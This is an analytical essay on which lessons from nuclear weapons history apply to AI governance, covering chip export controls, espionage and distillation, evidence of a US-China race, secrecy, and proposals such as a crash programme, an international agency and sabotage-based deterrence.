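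When Anthropic continued to refuse, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The military therefore still had a supplier after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance.

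Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

The department had a serious argument about civilian control, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. That argument supports letting the government decide how it uses what it buys, but it is a much weaker reason to penalise a company that declines to sell on those terms when the government could have bought from someone else.

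The administration has also influenced which models the public gets. In mid-2026, Anthropic withdrew a model called Fable in response to the government, and OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the administration's request, according to *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post that raises concerns about political control of what models say. Investors and executives quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

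Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that AI executives promised at a White House meeting to "self-police". After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported his proposal for a slowdown, but Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Xi Jinping also dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", and that a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

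## Which lessons carry over to AI

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the competition to build advanced AI "Manhattan Project 2", according to a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. Others cite the same history as a reason to slow AI down or put it under an international authority.

To apply a historical lesson to AI, someone has to show that a feature of the old case produced the outcome, explain the mechanism, and show that AI has both. For example, few countries have built atomic bombs, partly because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and suppliers can refuse to sell the means of making them. Even if AI is as dangerous as the bomb, anyone who wants to control AI chips in the same way has to show that advanced AI needs those chips, that few companies can make them, and that a country without them has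 no other way to build it.

Differences need the same scrutiny, because a difference matters only if it invalidates a step in the argument. Hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they aren't radioactive, but that has no bearing on whether officials will listen to warnings.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that use nuclear history or theory to draw conclusions about governing AI, and followed up their reference lists. The review covers 43 of them. It leaves out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case in any depth, and works that make no recommendations. The 43 fall into four problem areas:

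- the early development of a powerful technology, including scientific secrecy and the Baruch Plan
- international security, including races, deterrence and control of materials
- international institutions and agreements, especially the IAEA
- safety regulation within one country, which draws mostly on nuclear power

The work on domestic regulation is the most optimistic. Some of it recommends a nuclear safety rule that requires developers to show that a risk stays below a set limit before they go ahead. Other work looks at nuclear liability law, which requires a plant's operator to carry insurance and pay for accidents up to a cap.

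Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that many works that compare them are not meant to copy a nuclear policy. They borrow terms such as "deterrence" to describe how rivals behave, draw cautions from what failed or would fail for AI, and use the bold proposals of the 1940s to make similar proposals for AI respectable.

The reply works well for vocabulary, since a borrowed term can help even when it mainly shows how two cases differ. It works less well for cautions. Some researchers conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. That is a claim about causes in both cases, so it has to pass the full test. The plans of 1946 show that governments will discuss radical proposals, but not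 that the proposals would work.

Hatz selected works that use the nuclear comparison, so the review cannot show whether comparisons with aviation or the internet would be more useful.

### The case against the comparison

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina responded to calls for a crash programme to develop AI. They argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of an unusual set of circumstances, none of which applied to AI at the time. Most of the physics was known by 1942. The goal was so clear that everyone knew at the Trinity test that they had reached it. Refugees from Europe and the demands of war had brought most of the leading experts into one project. The government spent the equivalent of about $30 billion, and fear of Hitler made people work urgently.

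Some of that has changed. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected five American companies would spend roughly $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, which is many times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Developers have also made models far more capable without a settled theory of intelligence, so the missing theory has mattered less than Martin and Halina expected. Their point about the goal still holds. Researchers do not agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence, so nobody could be sure when a race to build it had ended.

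Martin and Halina see one likeness between AI and the atomic bomb. They expect AI's inventors, like the scientists who built the bomb, to foresee an arms race but have little say in how the government uses their invention. But they prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make the fullest case against borrowing nuclear controls. They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. They also argue that AI has no ingredient that suppliers can reliably withhold, because people can copy software and share technical knowledge indefinitely. Finally, they argue that a country with a slightly worse AI model is only slightly worse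 off, whereas having even one crude atomic bomb puts a country in a completely different position from having none. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven. They would rather rely on bodies that already set standards for widely used products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

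The article in War on the Rocks focuses on who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies face no comparable checks when they decide whether to release powerful models. Armed forces also guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by distributing their products as widely as they can. The article cites these differences as reasons for more government oversight, including delays to some releases. The differences also weaken the similarity that Martin and Halina found, since several of the people who run AI companies are the technical experts.

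Most people have also never seen AI cause a disaster. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the destruction of two cities showed everyone what atomic bombs could do before governments began to negotiate. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved thought they could not stop the spread, and governments took more than ten years to create the first international nuclear authority.

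The right comparison may depend on how AI develops. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that could do great harm, costs a lot to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI is just as dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering are a better model. If it poses little risk, the light governance of the internet may be enough. Today's AI does not fit neatly into one of these groups, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres but anyone can download a somewhat weaker one.

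### Safety work cannot wait for a lead

Ord uses the record of atomic espionage to argue that AI safety research has to happen alongside the work on making AI more capable. He rejects the suggestion to make AI more powerful first, then use a lead over rivals to work on safety just before it reaches human-level general intelligence. Key ideas from the American and British atomic projects reached Moscow between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI ideas leak as quickly, even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, rivals will be close behind and the leader will have almost no time left for safety.

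The argument depends on secrets leaking, rivals being able to use them quickly, and safety work taking longer than the remaining lead. Ord admits that the Soviet success may have been exceptional, because Moscow had invested heavily in spying and could recruit from communist societies abroad. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about catching spies. A better-run project might therefore leak less.

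The atomic case is also a weaker guide than it looks to how quickly rivals can use what they learn about AI. Soviet scientists had detailed plans for a plutonium bomb in 1945 but tested one only in 1949, because they still needed uranium and reactors. Stolen AI can be useful much sooner, because a thief who copies a model's weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

Rivals can also learn from AI without stealing anything. In *distillation*, developers train one model on the answers of another, which they can often get by using it as customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that American developers' advantage in computing power would put them about 13 months ahead of China without distillation. Their actual lead was about 6.5 months, so distillation may have roughly halved it. Nobody can observe what the lead would have been without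 distillation, and China denies that its developers distil American models maliciously. Even so, Ord's lesson seems to apply more strongly to AI than to the bomb, because foreign rivals had no similar way to learn from the bomb.

Nobody knows how long the safety work would take. If it took only a few weeks, a short lead would be enough, but planning on that would be reckless.

### Check that the race is real

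In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Belfield warned that people worried about AI might one day support an American crash programme because they feared a Chinese one, and only later find that China was not racing. To tell whether a rival is racing, Belfield suggested using spies and looking for large data centres, government spending and top researchers who have stopped publishing. This advice assumes that such evidence can be found and that people would act differently once they had it.

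Chinese companies are certainly competing to build advanced AI, whereas wartime Germany never seriously tried to build an atomic bomb. But the Chinese companies are behind, by 6.5 months according to an estimate in a study by the Institute for Progress. The same study put the American advantage in computing power for training at about 16 to 1 (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*).

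A study of a single site also supports this. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI examined a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that this is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much electricity the site could use and then estimated the number of chips. It checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

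Satellite images and comparisons of released models are much better evidence than American officials had about German physicists in 1942. But satellites cannot show what a data centre is training, and the comparisons leave out any models that the US or China is keeping secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, argued that the US government could not know how China was using its computing power unless rules made suppliers identify their customers.

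Better evidence might not change anyone's mind. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China is largely psychological, and that people sustain it by mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

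American officials kept building weapons after they learned that there was no German bomb and, later, no missile gap. If no lead would ever be enough, measuring the lead cannot settle whether to slow down. Belfield's advice is therefore more useful if governments and companies decide in advance how large a lead they need and what evidence would make them slow down. Even accurate evidence could support keeping up the pace, because a six-month lead may be too short to give up much of it safely.

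### What secrecy does to decisions

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damaged postwar American policy as well as trust between governments. A military plan of January 1946 relied on 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. The Joint Chiefs complained that Groves was keeping intelligence from them. The public was just as badly informed. In October 1947 about 60 per cent of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. Poor information made it easy to frighten people about spies, which strengthened Groves and others who wanted tighter control.

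The lesson is mainly about who needs to know what. There was good reason to hide the number of bombs from Moscow, but much less reason to hide it from the officers planning how to use them.

AI companies' unreleased models raise a similar problem. Legislators who do not know what these models can do may prepare for the wrong danger, and the people who do know gain influence over everyone else. But much more is public about AI than ever was about the bomb, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, so the lesson applies mainly to unreleased models and accidents inside the companies.

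It is harder to say whether openness would increase trust between the United States and China. Soviet officials who visited the former American germ weapons laboratories in 1972 were not reassured. Publishing everything would also give rivals and criminals the models' weights, the kind of leak Ord worries about. Companies can disclose what a model can do and how it failed its tests without explaining how to build it.

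### Chips in place of uranium

Supporters of chip controls point out that chips are physical objects and that very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia dominates their design. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. They argue that a country that cannot buy enough of these chips cannot train the most powerful models.

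The controls do seem to hold China back. Xataka's report on Horinger describes chips, not electricity, as China's main constraint. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

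But a sixteenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only about half a year. Distillation explains part of this, and better algorithms can also reduce the computing power needed. China can also import American-designed chips legally, smuggle them or rent them in data centres abroad, and ServerNews reports a forecast that such chips will provide about 65 per cent of the computing power available to China in 2027. Once a company has published a model's weights, others can run the model without the chips that trained it.

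The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than supporters of chip controls sometimes suggest. Control of nearly all the world's high-grade uranium ore delayed the Soviet bomb but did not prevent it. Export controls may similarly delay China without stopping it. Horowitz and Kahn agree, and think the main question is how to use the time gained. One answer, based on Ord's argument, is to spend it on safety.

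### Which differences matter

No single difference between AI and nuclear weapons defeats all four lessons. The one about chips suffers most.

| How AI differs | Lessons it weakens | Lessons it leaves standing or strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Companies own it | Chip control, because firms want to sell chips and access to them | Secrecy harms decisions, because firms can withhold facts as governments did |
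| Businesses and the public use it widely | Chip control, because the same chips have many harmless uses | Safety work cannot wait, because rivals can learn from products on sale |
| People can copy it | Chip control, once the weights are out | Safety work cannot wait |
| Its value grows by degrees | Chip control as a way of keeping AI from a rival altogether | Chip control as a way of slowing a rival; checking the race, because coming second may cost less than people fear |
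| It has not yet shown its worst dangers to everyone | None of the four directly, though agreement on any policy is harder | Secrecy harms decisions, because people depend more on what developers disclose |

The fourth row would change if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting advantage. A lead of a few months could then matter enormously, and the fear of coming second would be much more reasonable.

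AI's wide range of uses may be less of an obstacle to applying nuclear lessons than critics think. Röhrlich points out that nuclear technology never had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses either. Governments disagreed about where to draw one, and that disagreement was part of most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Three policies from one history

People have used this history to argue for a state crash programme, an international agency and a threat of sabotage. Each argument relies on a different part of it.

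A crash programme like the Manhattan Project would put money, experts and decisions under one authority. AI companies already have plenty of money, so a programme would mainly add state control. That could help with security, and it would answer the complaint in War on the Rocks that unelected executives have too much power. It could also make decisions as secret as they were in the 1940s. Martin and Halina doubt that many people who call for such a programme would want scientists taken from their jobs and confined to a remote government laboratory. The programme might also convince China that it must start its own. A government can oversee private companies without taking any of these risks.

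Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have proposed an international agency modelled on the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested something similar. Such an agency could set standards, inspect developers and help countries share the benefits. Most of the studies in Hatz's review that discuss this idea stress its limits. The IAEA has often struggled to enforce its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI changes faster than international bodies do. But one study in the review argues that inspection could still work if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

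Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Hatz cites an argument that the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The United States and China do not yet have a comparable shared interest in limiting AI. Röhrlich writes that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

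Two political scientists, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, suggest a narrower approach in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection edited for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. They think ordinary arms control fits AI badly, because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This could help with weapons but would do little about a civilian model that was dangerous in itself.

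Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz summarises, propose a form of deterrence modelled on the Cold War. Neither superpower could then launch a nuclear attack without expecting to be destroyed in return, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Under the proposed AI version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", each state would know that rivals could sabotage its data centres if it tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, so none would try. The proposal is attractive because it needs no treaty and little trust, and because large data centres are hard to hide.

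But this works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. Here a state would have to act before its rival finished, relying on intelligence about how close the rival was. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology, whether or not they are right. A false alarm like the missile gap could therefore lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Sabotage can also be covert, which makes it hard to know whom to punish, and states can protect or conceal their computers.

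The Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in Norway are a closer precedent than mutual assured destruction. These preventive wartime attacks hindered Germany's nuclear project but did not create a stable balance between the two sides. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that states will consider sabotage, but nuclear history offers little evidence that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

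### Famous failures and quiet successes

What people learn can depend on which cases they choose. Researchers often return to the Baruch Plan and the missile gap because both are dramatic and well documented. Röhrlich notes that governments have made international rules for new technologies since they founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, but few people cite telegraph rules when they argue about AI. Someone who studied only the famous failures could easily conclude that international control never works.

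Nuclear weapons have also spread less widely than President John F. Kennedy feared. He thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Controls deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much, because some countries may never have wanted a bomb.

Belfield's essay also rests on selected cases. It can warn people to check whether a race is real, but it gives no reason to assume that the next one will be imaginary too.

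Studying more technologies helps only if researchers choose them well. Vermeer chose four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so the selection reflects what was prominent in the debate. A better approach is to start with a feature, such as a dangerous technology that rival states both want, and study every case that has it, including those with uneventful outcomes.

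Zaidi and Dafoe offer a partial solution to the problem of learning from a single case. They warn that the struggle over international control after 1945 is only one observation, because one different event might have changed how it ended. They therefore put less weight on its failure than on the many smaller decisions along the way, such as how officials reacted to news of Soviet spies. Those decisions provide more evidence about how governments behave, although the same few people made most of them.
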